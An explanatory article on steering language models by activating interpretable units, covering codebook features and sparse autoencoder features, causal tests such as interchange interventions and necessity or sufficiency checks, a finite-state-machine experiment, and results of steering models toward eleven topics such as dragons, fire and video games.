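# Steering language models by activating interpretable codes: how it works and what it shows about topic control

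## What is an interpretable code, and what happens when one is activated?

Steering by interpretable codes changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model while it runs, leaving the prompt and trained weights as they were. The method describes the model's internal state using a large dictionary of learned vectors, only a few of which are in use at any moment. If one of these vectors tends to be in use when the text is about dragons, a researcher can force it on while the model writes a story and see whether a dragon appears. This gives some control over the output. It also tests whether the vector influences what the model writes, because forcing on a vector that merely accompanied text about dragons, with no effect on the rest of the computation, would not add dragons to the story.

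Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built such a dictionary into the network itself and called its entries codes. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and train a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's internal state into parts. The entries in the autoencoder's dictionary are called features. "Unit" is the general word for a code, a feature or a single neuron.

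### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Most language models today are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. It then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network). Each block takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the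 outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mixture of the information stored at earlier tokens and adds it to the current token. For example, the token "it" can pick up information about a dog mentioned in the previous sentence. An MLP block works on one token at a time and consists of neurons, which each hold a single number.

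An activation is the vector that some part of the network, such as one head, produces for one token. A forward pass is one run of the tokens through all the layers. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so what a head adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Changing one head's activation can therefore affect every later layer and the model's output.

### Why single neurons make poor units

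A neuron is an obvious but often poor choice of what to switch on, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Forcing it on would push the model towards all of these at once, so the result would be hard to interpret as evidence about any one of them.

A widely held explanation is superposition. A space with n dimensions has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference, so that when one concept is present, others seem faintly present too. This interference does little harm if concepts are rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in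 *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had to represent five artificial features with two numbers. The network stored only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were mostly off.

Those networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data. For real language models, superposition is still a hypothesis about the cause, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) present it as one in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for vectors that span multiple neurons, and there should be many more of these vectors than neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

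### The codebook step

A codebook is a list of vectors, called codes, each the same length as the activation it replaces. In most of Tamkin and colleagues' models, a codebook holds 10,000 codes. The idea comes from vector quantization, a technique originally developed for data compression, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in its summary.

For every token, the codebook does the following to the activation a. It first computes the cosine similarity between a and each code c:

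sim(a, c) = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The similarity between the activation a and a code is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The codebook keeps the k codes with the highest similarity and adds them up, and the sum replaces a as the input to the rest of the network. The sum is unweighted, so each of the k codes enters at its full, fixed size.

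Take an activation (2, 1), a codebook of four codes, and k = 2.

| Code | a · c | Length of c | Cosine similarity | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 0.95 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | no |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 1 | −0.89 | no |

The codebook selects the codes (1, 1) and (1, 0) and outputs their sum, (2, 1). The sum equals the activation here only because of the numbers chosen for the example. An activation of (2, 0.5) would select the same two codes and also produce (2, 1). So would (4, 2), since cosine similarity ignores length. The output depends only on which codes are nearest, so finer differences between activations are lost.

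Tamkin and colleagues calculated how much information is lost. A choice of 8 codes out of 10,000, ignoring order, can convey at most 91 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices, rounded up), while a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits.

The larger of the two language models has a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and 16 attention heads per layer, each with its own codebook. Together, the heads of one layer can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token, about eleven times less than the full vector holds. This limit applies only to what goes through a codebook. The token embedding enters the residual stream uncompressed, as do the outputs of the MLP blocks when only the attention heads have codebooks, so a handful of codes does not capture the whole state of such a model.

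### Where the codebooks sit and how the model learns them

Codebooks can be placed on attention heads or MLP blocks. Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output just before it is projected into the residual stream. On an MLP block, the codebook acts on the block's output just before it is added to the residual stream. Both placements leave the residual stream itself intact, which matters because deep networks train badly without it.

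The topic experiments used attention-head codebooks with k = 8 in two models. One has a single layer and 21 million parameters and was fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The other, from the Pythia family of open models, has 24 layers and 410 million parameters and was fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. This larger model has 16 heads in each layer, which gives it 384 codebooks and about 3.8 million codes.

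Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained model, insert the codebooks, and go on training the network and the codes together. The quantity to be minimised is a sum of two losses:

L = L_LM + λ · L_MSE, with λ = 1

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, the negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. It trains the network to predict text well despite the codebooks. L_MSE is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between a codebook's input and output. It is included because the cosine similarity used to select codes ignores their length, so codes could grow without limit, which made training unstable. The reconstruction loss adjusts only the codes, pulling them towards the activations. Letting it also pull the activations towards the codes damaged the model's abilities.

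Training uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the network would alter the loss. But picking the top k codes has no useful gradient, since a small change in an activation usually leaves the same codes selected. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the discrete step as smooth when computing gradients. Here, the codes selected on a forward pass receive gradients and the rest receive none.

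A code that is never selected never improves, and many codes end up unused. In a small test model whose only inputs were digits, the codebook on the first MLP block used 11 of its 10,000 codes. But starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training in some way.

When Tamkin and colleagues fitted codebooks to a frozen model instead of fine-tuning it, the resulting models predicted text much worse. Even with fine-tuning, the models usually lose some accuracy.

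Neither loss refers to concepts a person would recognise, so a code is interpretable only if someone reads many passages in which it is active and finds a description that fits them. Tamkin and colleagues found codes that fit "months of the year", "names starting with B", "negative emotions" and "fighting". The description is the code's label, but it may not specify exactly which words activate the code. The code labelled "fighting" may be active on the word "the" next to "quarrel" and inactive on "quarrel" itself, perhaps because the network stores information at a neighbouring token and retrieves it later through attention. Most codes in the one-layer model had a comprehensible label, but many in larger models did not.

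### Forcing a code on

So far, an "active" code has been one that the codebook selected because it resembled the activation. Activating a code means adding it to the sum regardless of the activation. The sum has room for only k codes, so adding one requires removing at least one other, and Tamkin and colleagues do this in two ways.

One-code replacement replaces the weakest active code with the chosen code. In the example, suppose the chosen code is (0, 1). The weakest active code is (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for (1, 1). Replacing it changes the codebook's output from (2, 1) to (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (1, 2).

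All-codes replacement replaces all k active codes with copies of the chosen one, so nothing of the original activation is left. With k = 2, the output is (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2).

The second version is a much more drastic intervention than the first, more so than it appears from the toy numbers. After all-codes replacement, a head's output no longer depends on the text, because it is k times the same code for every token. Ordinary operation could never produce that output, since the top k are always k different codes. With one-code replacement, the input still determines the other k − 1 codes. In a model with k = 1, the two versions are the same.

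To steer a model towards a topic, Tamkin and colleagues first look for topic codes, which are active on much of a text about that topic. They then activate these codes at every token of the prompt and every token the model generates. Each altered sum goes through its head's projection into the residual stream, where later blocks process it with the rest of the stream. This shifts the next-token probabilities but doesn't directly insert any words. Although the codes are active from the start, the topic often appears only many words into the text, at a point where it fits.

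The "one code" version can activate more than one code, because a topic usually has several codes in several heads. If a codebook contains m codes for the topic, the one-code version replaces the m weakest active codes with them, while the all-codes version picks one of the m at random and copies it into every place. For video games, the larger model had 18 topic codes in four heads, so the one-code version filled an average of four or five of the eight places in each of those heads. For songs, it had 17 codes in 11 heads, or between one and two places each. The one-code intervention is therefore stronger for some topics than for others, which matters when comparing them. Both versions still change only a small part of the network, such as four of 384 heads for video games.

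### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model as it is. Researchers record the model's activations on a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to rewrite each one as a weighted sum of learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, using the residual stream at its middle layer. For an activation x, the autoencoder's reconstruction is

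x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f(x) says how strongly that feature is active. The strength comes from a simple formula, f(x) = ReLU(w · x + β), where w and β are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, so that most features stay at zero on any one token. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

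Like a code, a feature is one entry in a large dictionary and is off most of the time, but it can be active to different degrees. Tamkin and colleagues regard this as a drawback because it is unclear what a middling value means. It may reflect uncertainty about whether the concept is present, or it may mean the concept is weakly present. A later layer could also treat low, medium and high values along one direction as three separate signals. A code avoids this ambiguity because it is either on or off, but the network then needs several codes together to represent degrees of something like sentiment.

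The autoencoder's reconstruction is also incomplete. In Templeton and colleagues' case, it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part it misses, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Feeding x̂ back into the model in place of x would discard e, and any change in the output might come from that loss. The two usual ways of activating a feature both avoid this problem.

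The first is to set the feature to a chosen value v, often called clamping. One replaces f(x) by v in the sum, leaves the other features alone, and adds the error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (v − f(x)) d

The second is to add a fixed multiple α of the direction, without asking how active the feature already is:

x′ = x + α d

If the feature was off, clamping it to v and adding α times its direction give the same result when α = v. If it was on, the results differ. Suppose the activation is again (2, 1), and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (1.8, 0.9), using a feature along (1, 0) at strength 1.8 and one along (0, 1) at 0.9. The error is (0.2, 0.1). Setting the second feature to 5 and adding back the error gives (2, 5.1), while adding 5 times the feature's direction to the original activation gives (2, 6). Clamping brings the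 feature to the same level at every token, whereas addition changes every token's activation by the same amount.

In both results the first number is still 2, because activating a feature doesn't directly remove anything, though a large enough addition can outweigh what was there. With codebooks, the chosen code has to displace others, so replacing one code cut the first number from 2 to 1, and replacing all the codes cut it to 0.

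A researcher who steers with a feature must choose how large to make its value. Templeton and colleagues express the value as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum. Both values are far above what the features reach on ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues consider it an advantage of codes that nobody has to search for the right strength, because a code has only one size. This is true of a single copy, but all-codes replacement with k = 8 inserts eight copies, which amounts to a steering strength of eight.

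## How can activating a code test a hypothesis about what it encodes?

A label such as "fire" is a guess about what a code does in the network. Tamkin and colleagues base the label on the passages where the code is active, in which words like "candle", "matches" and "lighters" suggest that it helps to represent fire. They then test the guess by activating the code on other text and checking whether the output shifts towards the topic of fire.

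Researchers have to predict what a code will do before they activate it. Generated text is always about something, so anyone who activates the code first will probably find a description that fits the result, but the text can't test a description that was chosen to fit it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, apply this rule strictly to sparse-autoencoder features. They fix the feature, its place in the network, the way of changing it and the measure of success before they run the final tests on new data.

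### What the activating passages leave open

A unit can track a concept perfectly without affecting the output. For example, a network that adds numbers might have an internal value that always equals the first input but that no later layer uses. Comparing this value with the inputs would show a perfect match, but changing it would not change any of the network's answers.

Another possibility is a common cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Earlier layers may represent some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusals even if they did not cause them.

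Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which concerns whether A occurs together with B. The middle rung is intervention, which concerns whether changing A changes B. The top rung is counterfactual, which concerns whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A list of passages that activate a unit is evidence only of association, and so is a label's success in predicting which new passages will activate it. Labels can score well on such predictions even when the units come from random structure.

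A strongly active feature does not necessarily have a large effect. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared how active features were with the effect of removing them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that this effect correlated much more closely with attribution, a quick estimate of the effect, than with activity. Most researchers still begin their search for features with activity because that is what they can read off from text.

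### A test with a known answer

Tamkin and colleagues tested the two steps in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small transformers on sequences from a finite-state machine, an abstract device that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Their machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten possible next states, chosen at random in advance, and the machine moves to each of them with probability 0.1.

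Each state is given to the model as two tokens, one per digit, with nothing to mark where one state ends and the next begins. The sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. Predicting well requires grouping the digits correctly, identifying the current state and having learned its ten successors. The model that Tamkin and colleagues examined has four layers, four attention heads per layer and activations of 128 numbers. It has a codebook on every head and every MLP block, each with k = 1.

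The MLP blocks of the last three layers contain two families of codes. A state code is active on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 of state 40. A state-plus-digit code is active on a particular digit immediately after a particular state, such as a 5 after state 40. The machine allows 686 of these combinations, fewer than the 1,000 one might expect, because several successors of a state often begin with the same digit. Each MLP layer has only 128 neurons, too few for every combination to have its own.

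Tamkin and colleagues then treated each state code as a detector for its state and compared it with single neurons. Precision is the share of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it catches. A neuron takes a range of values, so they set each neuron's threshold to match the code's recall and kept the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, against 70.5% for the best neurons.

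This is strong evidence of association, but association does not establish that a code has a function. In the same network, some attention codes are active on all states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states are unrelated in the machine. We cannot determine from the activating tokens alone whether these codes are a step towards identifying the full state or leftovers with no function.

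For the second step, Tamkin and colleagues took a token at which the machine was in one state, A, replaced the active MLP codes with those for another state, B, and reran the rest of the forward pass. If the codes represent the state, the model should now predict the next digit as if the machine were in B, even though the preceding digits still indicate A. This prediction is exact because B's successors determine how probable each next digit should be.

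They measured the result by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which expresses how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. It compares each with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

The sums run over all possible next tokens x, and tokens with probability zero contribute nothing. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has nonzero probability in both.

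Suppose that A leads to 1 or 2 with probability 0.5 each, and B leads to 2 or 3 with the same probabilities. Over the digits 1, 2 and 3, the distributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and the divergence between them is 0.5. If the swap changes the model's prediction from A's distribution to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the divergence between that prediction and B's distribution is 0.054. Tamkin and colleagues scale their results so that the divergence before the swap is 1. On that scale, the divergence after this swap would be 0.11.

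Across 500 random state transitions, changing the state codes in the MLP layers from state A's to state B's moved the prediction, on average, most of the way to B's distribution. Changing the state-plus-digit codes made the two almost identical. Damage to the network could not explain this. A damaged network might stop predicting A's successors, but there is no reason it would predict B's instead, especially when B differed from one trial to the next.

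### What qualifies the result

Changing several MLP layers together brought the prediction much closer to the target than changing a single MLP layer, or changing all the attention layers but no MLP layers. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the information about the state is stored mainly across several MLP layers. They therefore confirmed a hypothesis about a group of codes. A researcher who activated only one of those codes would have seen a weak effect and might have rejected a correct label.

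Many codes also cover more than one state, and states increasingly share codes in the later layers. The Stanford AI Lab summary describes the model as giving almost every state its own code, which fits the early layers better. Some sharing is unavoidable because the last MLP layer uses only 247 codes, while there are 100 states and 686 state-plus-digit combinations to represent.

States that share a code tend to have similar next-token distributions. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network shifts, layer by layer, from identifying the state to preparing its next-token prediction. If so, "a 3 or a 7 is likely next" might be a better label than "state 42" for a code in a late layer. The swap cannot show which label is better, because we would expect the same change in the output under either one.

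The third qualification concerns the model itself. Tamkin and colleagues had each model generate sequences and measured the share of its transitions that the machine allows. If each next state were picked at random, 10% of the transitions would be allowed.

| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
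| attention and MLP (the model tested) | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

The tested model makes invalid transitions more than a third of the time, compared with about 3% for the model without codebooks. Next-token accuracy hardly differs between them, because even a perfect model cannot predict which of ten valid successors comes next. With codebooks on both kinds of block, performance recovers only at much higher k, where each code is one of many in a sum and swapping one does not replace a block's whole output. The clean result therefore comes from the setting in which codebooks reduce performance most. It shows that codes can have the causal role their labels suggest in a network that training has forced to depend on one code at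 a time.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Activating a code shows that it can produce an effect, but not whether the model normally relies on it for that effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a component as sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it.

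Steering tests whether a code is sufficient for a behaviour only in a loose sense, because the rest of the network keeps running and may contribute much of what produces the behaviour. For example, activating a dragon code might produce dragons in a children's story but nothing recognisable in an article about tax law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes steering as evidence of sufficiency "in a context", and removal as evidence of necessity on a particular distribution of inputs.

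Che and Li examined a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B model that is active on names the model knows nothing about. Earlier researchers had found that steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this on 400 questions about unknown people, films, cities and songs. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%.

They then set the feature, at the name only, to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they set the feature at the same token to the value reached in the strong steering, which is higher than any value in the unedited data, the share rose by 12 points. Setting a different direction, associated with refusing instructions, to a value it reaches on ordinary text raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect such effects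 where they exist.

Che and Li's main tests use pairs of matched inputs, such as a question about a known film and one about an unknown film. "Installation" copies the unit's value from the input that shows the behaviour into the one that does not, and "removal" copies it the other way. "Rescue" changes an earlier part of the network so that both the unit and the behaviour change, then restores only the unit and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Installation tests whether the unit is enough to produce the behaviour, while removal and rescue test whether the model uses the unit. Che and Li report installation and removal effects as fractions of the natural difference between the two inputs, and rescue effects as fractions of the change that the earlier edit caused.

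| Unit | Behaviour | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features together, Pythia-70M | singular or plural verb | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| direction in Llama 3.1 8B | declining to answer | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| direction in Gemma 2 2B | declining to answer | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| single feature in Gemma 2 2B | declining to answer | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |

The two directions are differences between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama, installing the direction's value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it makes little difference. In Gemma, removing it has a larger effect than installing it. The single feature had passed the usual steering test, but both effects are too small to distinguish from zero.

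A unit may still be relevant even if removing it has no effect, because a network can hold the same information in several places. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses features to study chatbot personas, gives this as one reason to prefer steering to removal. If a researcher removes the information at one token, the model can recover it from another. The state machine has a similar problem because its MLP layers overlap in what they represent.

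Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also disagree because of how components connect. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), describe a small circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head picks up "Nobel", and a later neuron combines the head's output with "Peace". Damaging the head, the neuron or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone repairs a damaged run, because the other components act through it. Neither the head nor the embeddings are sufficient alone.

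The choice of replacement for a removed value also matters. Setting it to zero is common, but zero is not a neutral value for a network that rarely or never produces it, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Alternatives are the unit's average value or its value on another input. In a codebook model, deleting an active code leaves a sum of k − 1 codes, which never occurred in training. Replacing the deleted code with the next most similar one avoids this, but that code may carry much of the same information.

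A code's effect should also be specific, so activating a dragon code should introduce dragons rather than, say, fire. Swapping one code for another tests this because the hypothesis predicts a different result for each replacement. In the state machine, a swap also removes A's code as it installs B's, because with k = 1 the two can't be active together.

A random-direction control repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. This matters most when the expected effect could also come from simply damaging the model. A random vector is unlikely to fill a story with dragons, but it might well make a model give wrong answers, refuse or repeat itself.

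Random units can serve the same purpose. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether a chosen set of features is enough to restore a model's answer. On average, the set restored the answer to 1.05 times its original probability. For comparison, the study draws an equal number of features at random from those involved in the model's prediction, 20 times for each example. Without this comparison, the result could mean that almost any set of that size restores the answer.

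### Interchange interventions

Tamkin and colleagues compare their swap to an interchange intervention, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Researchers replace part of a network's internal state with its value on another input, then check whether the output changes as their hypothesis about the network predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) uses this method to test whether a network's internal representations play the same causal roles as the variables of a simpler, interpretable model.

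A Stanford AI Lab post illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a sum S, then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the answer is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the answer is 15. Running this two-step model on (1, 3, 5), but replacing S with the 9 from the other input, should give 9 + 5 = 14.

The researcher then looks for a part of the network that might hold S. They record its value on (4, 5, 6), insert that value while the network processes (1, 3, 5), and check whether the output is 14. A network that adds correctly in some other way would still give 9 for (1, 3, 5) and 15 for (4, 5, 6), so ordinary testing would not reveal the difference. But it would fail the swap, because the inserted value would not act as a sum of the first two numbers.

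If the two models agree on every such swap, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions inside the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output after a swap matches the simple model's. A high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested, but *PLOT* (2026) stresses that it does not establish an exact abstraction.

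In the codebook experiment, the simple model is a finite-state machine whose only variable is the current state. Setting this variable to B should have the same effect as inserting B's codes. The two effects match well for the next token, but the shared codes suggest that a coarser variable, which groups states with similar continuations, fits the later layers better. The variable also spans several layers, so a fair test has to change all of them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical account, extends interchange interventions to variables that are not located in a single part of a network.

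The codebook swap differs from a standard interchange in how the new value is chosen. An interchange copies the value that another input produced, while Tamkin and colleagues choose a code by its label. When k = 1 and the label is accurate, the two methods are nearly equivalent, because the chosen code is the complete output that the codebook would give in state B. Replacing all the codes at k = 8 has no such equivalent in ordinary operation.

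### Why natural text is harder

The state machine supplies a correct distribution for every state, but "dragon" has no such distribution, because a story with a dragon in it can continue in countless ways and most of its words have nothing to do with dragons. The hypothesis that a code encodes "dragon" therefore leads to a much weaker prediction, that activating the code will make stories mention dragons more often. One steered story cannot confirm this, since an unsteered story might have had a dragon too. The test needs many stories, a measure of how often unsteered stories mention dragons, and a rule for what counts as a mention.

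Even the association step has no established correct answers to check against. To compare codes with neurons on natural text, Tamkin and colleagues wrote search patterns for simple features, such as four-digit numbers beginning with 2 for years in the 2000s. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons. But some patterns were incomplete, such as the one for countries, which missed some names and spellings. Tamkin and colleagues had also selected codes that already looked interpretable and written the patterns to fit them, which may have favoured the codes.

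Several labels could also explain the same rise in mentions. Activating a code for fairy tales, for frightening animals or for the word "dragon" itself would in each case bring more dragons into children's stories. Telling these labels apart requires checking outcomes that would differ between them, such as whether castles and wolves also become more common. A stricter test would be to replace the fire codes with dragon codes in a story already about fire, and predict that the story will mention fire less as dragons appear.

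Some questions about natural language have known answers. For example, the verb should be "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". This allowed Che and Li to measure exactly how much of the difference between the singular and plural cases their 147 features accounted for. A topic has no opposite to form such a pair, so experiments with topic codes compare how often the steered and unsteered texts mention the topic.

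## How often did activating topic codes change what the model wrote about?

Tamkin and colleagues report results for eleven topics, and activating a topic's codes made the model mention it more often in every case. The clearest result was for fire, where the share of children's stories that mentioned it rose from 2.5% to 100%. The weakest was for songs, where the share of Wikipedia-style texts that mentioned them rose from 20% to 32.5%. A program counted mentions by searching for words, and each percentage seems to come from only 40 texts. These limits make the songs result less certain, but the fire result is large enough to hold despite them.

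### Finding the topic codes

Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than 50% of the tokens in a sequence, because a topic lasts longer than most things a code might track. A story about a dragon stays on that topic for most of its length, while a code for months of the year is active only on an occasional word. They took the idea from earlier work by Tamkin, Dan Jurafsky and Goodman, which connects different linguistic phenomena to how quickly activations vary over a text.

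With 8 of 10,000 codes active on each token, the average code is active on 0.08% of tokens. A code at the threshold is active more than 600 times as often. But in the children's-story model, a few codes are active extremely often and many hardly ever. A code that is active nearly everywhere would pass the threshold on text about any topic, so Tamkin and colleagues checked the remaining codes by hand. They read the passages in which each one was active and kept the codes that were also frequently active on other texts about the same topic.

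They do not report how many codes passed the threshold or how many of those they rejected, and another researcher might have kept a different set. But by their account, they chose codes using only the texts that activated them, not what the model wrote when they forced the codes on, so the steering results test a prediction made beforehand.

Tamkin and colleagues activated the topic's codes throughout both the prompt and the generated text. The prompt could be as short as the marker that begins a sequence. Despite its name, one-code replacement activated 8 to 18 codes across the network, depending on the topic, while all-codes replacement activated one from each codebook, or 4 to 11 in total. They tried both versions on the 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, but reported only the one-code version for the one-layer model trained on children's stories.

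### Results for the eleven topics

The percentages below are the shares of generated texts that mention the topic. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of codes activated.

| Topic | Training text | Unsteered | One code per codebook | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | Wikipedia | 2.5% | 55% (18) | 75% (4) |
| Football | Wikipedia | 7.5% | 47.5% (18) | 95% (8) |
| Movie | Wikipedia | 27.5% | 42.5% (12) | 90% (5) |
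| Song | Wikipedia | 20% | 32.5% (17) | 85% (11) |
| Dragon | children's stories | 2.5% | 65% (8) | – |
| Slide | children's stories | 2.5% | 95% (12) | – |
| Friend | children's stories | 42.5% | 75% (9) | – |
| Flower | children's stories | 0% | 90% (8) | – |
| Fire | children's stories | 2.5% | 100% (16) | – |
| Baby | children's stories | 0% | 90% (15) | – |
| Princess | children's stories | 40% | 87.5% (14) | – |

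The unsteered column shows how often each topic appeared without steering, and this baseline varies greatly between topics. Five of the story topics almost never appeared without steering, so the codes caused nearly all the mentions of them in steered stories. Friends and princesses already appeared in two out of five unsteered stories, so their frequency had less room to rise, and it is harder to tell whether the codes caused any particular story to mention them.

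The one-code version worked better in the small model (65% to 100%) than in the large one (32.5% to 55%). One possible reason is that the small model has only one layer, so only an MLP block comes between its attention heads and the final prediction, while in the 24-layer model many later blocks can dilute or cancel what a few heads add. Another is that the small model learned from children's stories, which use a small vocabulary and cover a narrow range of subjects, and a dragon fits into almost any of them. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

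In the large model, the all-codes version succeeded in 86% of texts across the four topics. Tamkin and colleagues call this almost all of them, which is fair for football (95%) but generous for video games, where a quarter of the texts missed the topic.

The intervention was stronger for some topics than for others, so the one-code column does not rank how well the codes encode their topics. Video games had the densest intervention and the largest gain (52.5 percentage points), while songs had the sparsest and the smallest (12.5 points). Movies and football do not fit this pattern, because the intervention filled slightly more of the eight places in each affected codebook for movies (2.4 on average) than for football (2.25), but movies gained 15 points and football gained 40. Four topics are too few to establish a relationship, but the poor result for songs may be due more to the six or seven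 original codes left in place than to a wrong label.

### What the steered texts look like

One story steered towards dragons opens like many of the model's unsteered stories, with a little girl named Lily. She is excited to go outside and explore, then flies over the trees and sees "a big, scary dragon". The word "dragon" is the 31st word of the story.

A weak, constant push toward "dragon" would also cause such delays, which Tamkin and colleagues attribute to context. If the codes gave every word a 1% chance of being "dragon", its first appearance would be at the 100th word, on average, and about 65% of stories would include it within 105 words. The sample shows some sensitivity to context, because "dragon" comes after "a big, scary", where a noun belongs. One could measure this sensitivity better by comparing the probability of "dragon" at each position with and without the codes. If Tamkin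 and colleagues are right, the difference should be concentrated where a dragon would make sense.

If a topic can take dozens of words to appear, a longer text is more likely to mention it. The 65% for dragons therefore applies only to texts of the length Tamkin and colleagues generated, and they do not report that length.

In samples from the larger model, the same opening led to different topics when different codes were active. Given "The war was fought", the unsteered model wrote about Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With the video-game codes active, it made the war the subject of a game "released to critical acclaim" and went on to praise a new console. With the football codes active, it wrote one sentence about the war, then turned to the Cardinals of the All-America Football Conference in the summer of 1946. Given "The team won", the unsteered model wrote about a Grand Prix, and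 the steered model wrote about a Grammy Award for a gospel album. The facts are unreliable in both the steered and unsteered texts.

In this example, "football" meant American football. Tamkin and colleagues seem to have meant the label to cover soccer too, since their search terms include "soccer" and "fifa". One text is not enough to tell which sport the 18 codes favour, or whether some represent American football, some soccer and some team sports in general. Nor is the overall count, because "football", "player" and "league" are common in writing about both sports. Counting terms such as "quarterback" and "midfielder" separately in the same texts could show this.

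Several of the children's stories make little sense, including two that count as successes. In the one steered towards slides, the main character is a cake that wants to escape and see the world, thinks about how to use the slide, and asks its mother for help. In the one about a princess, the princess announces that she wants to be a princess and "ride the big, pretty castle".

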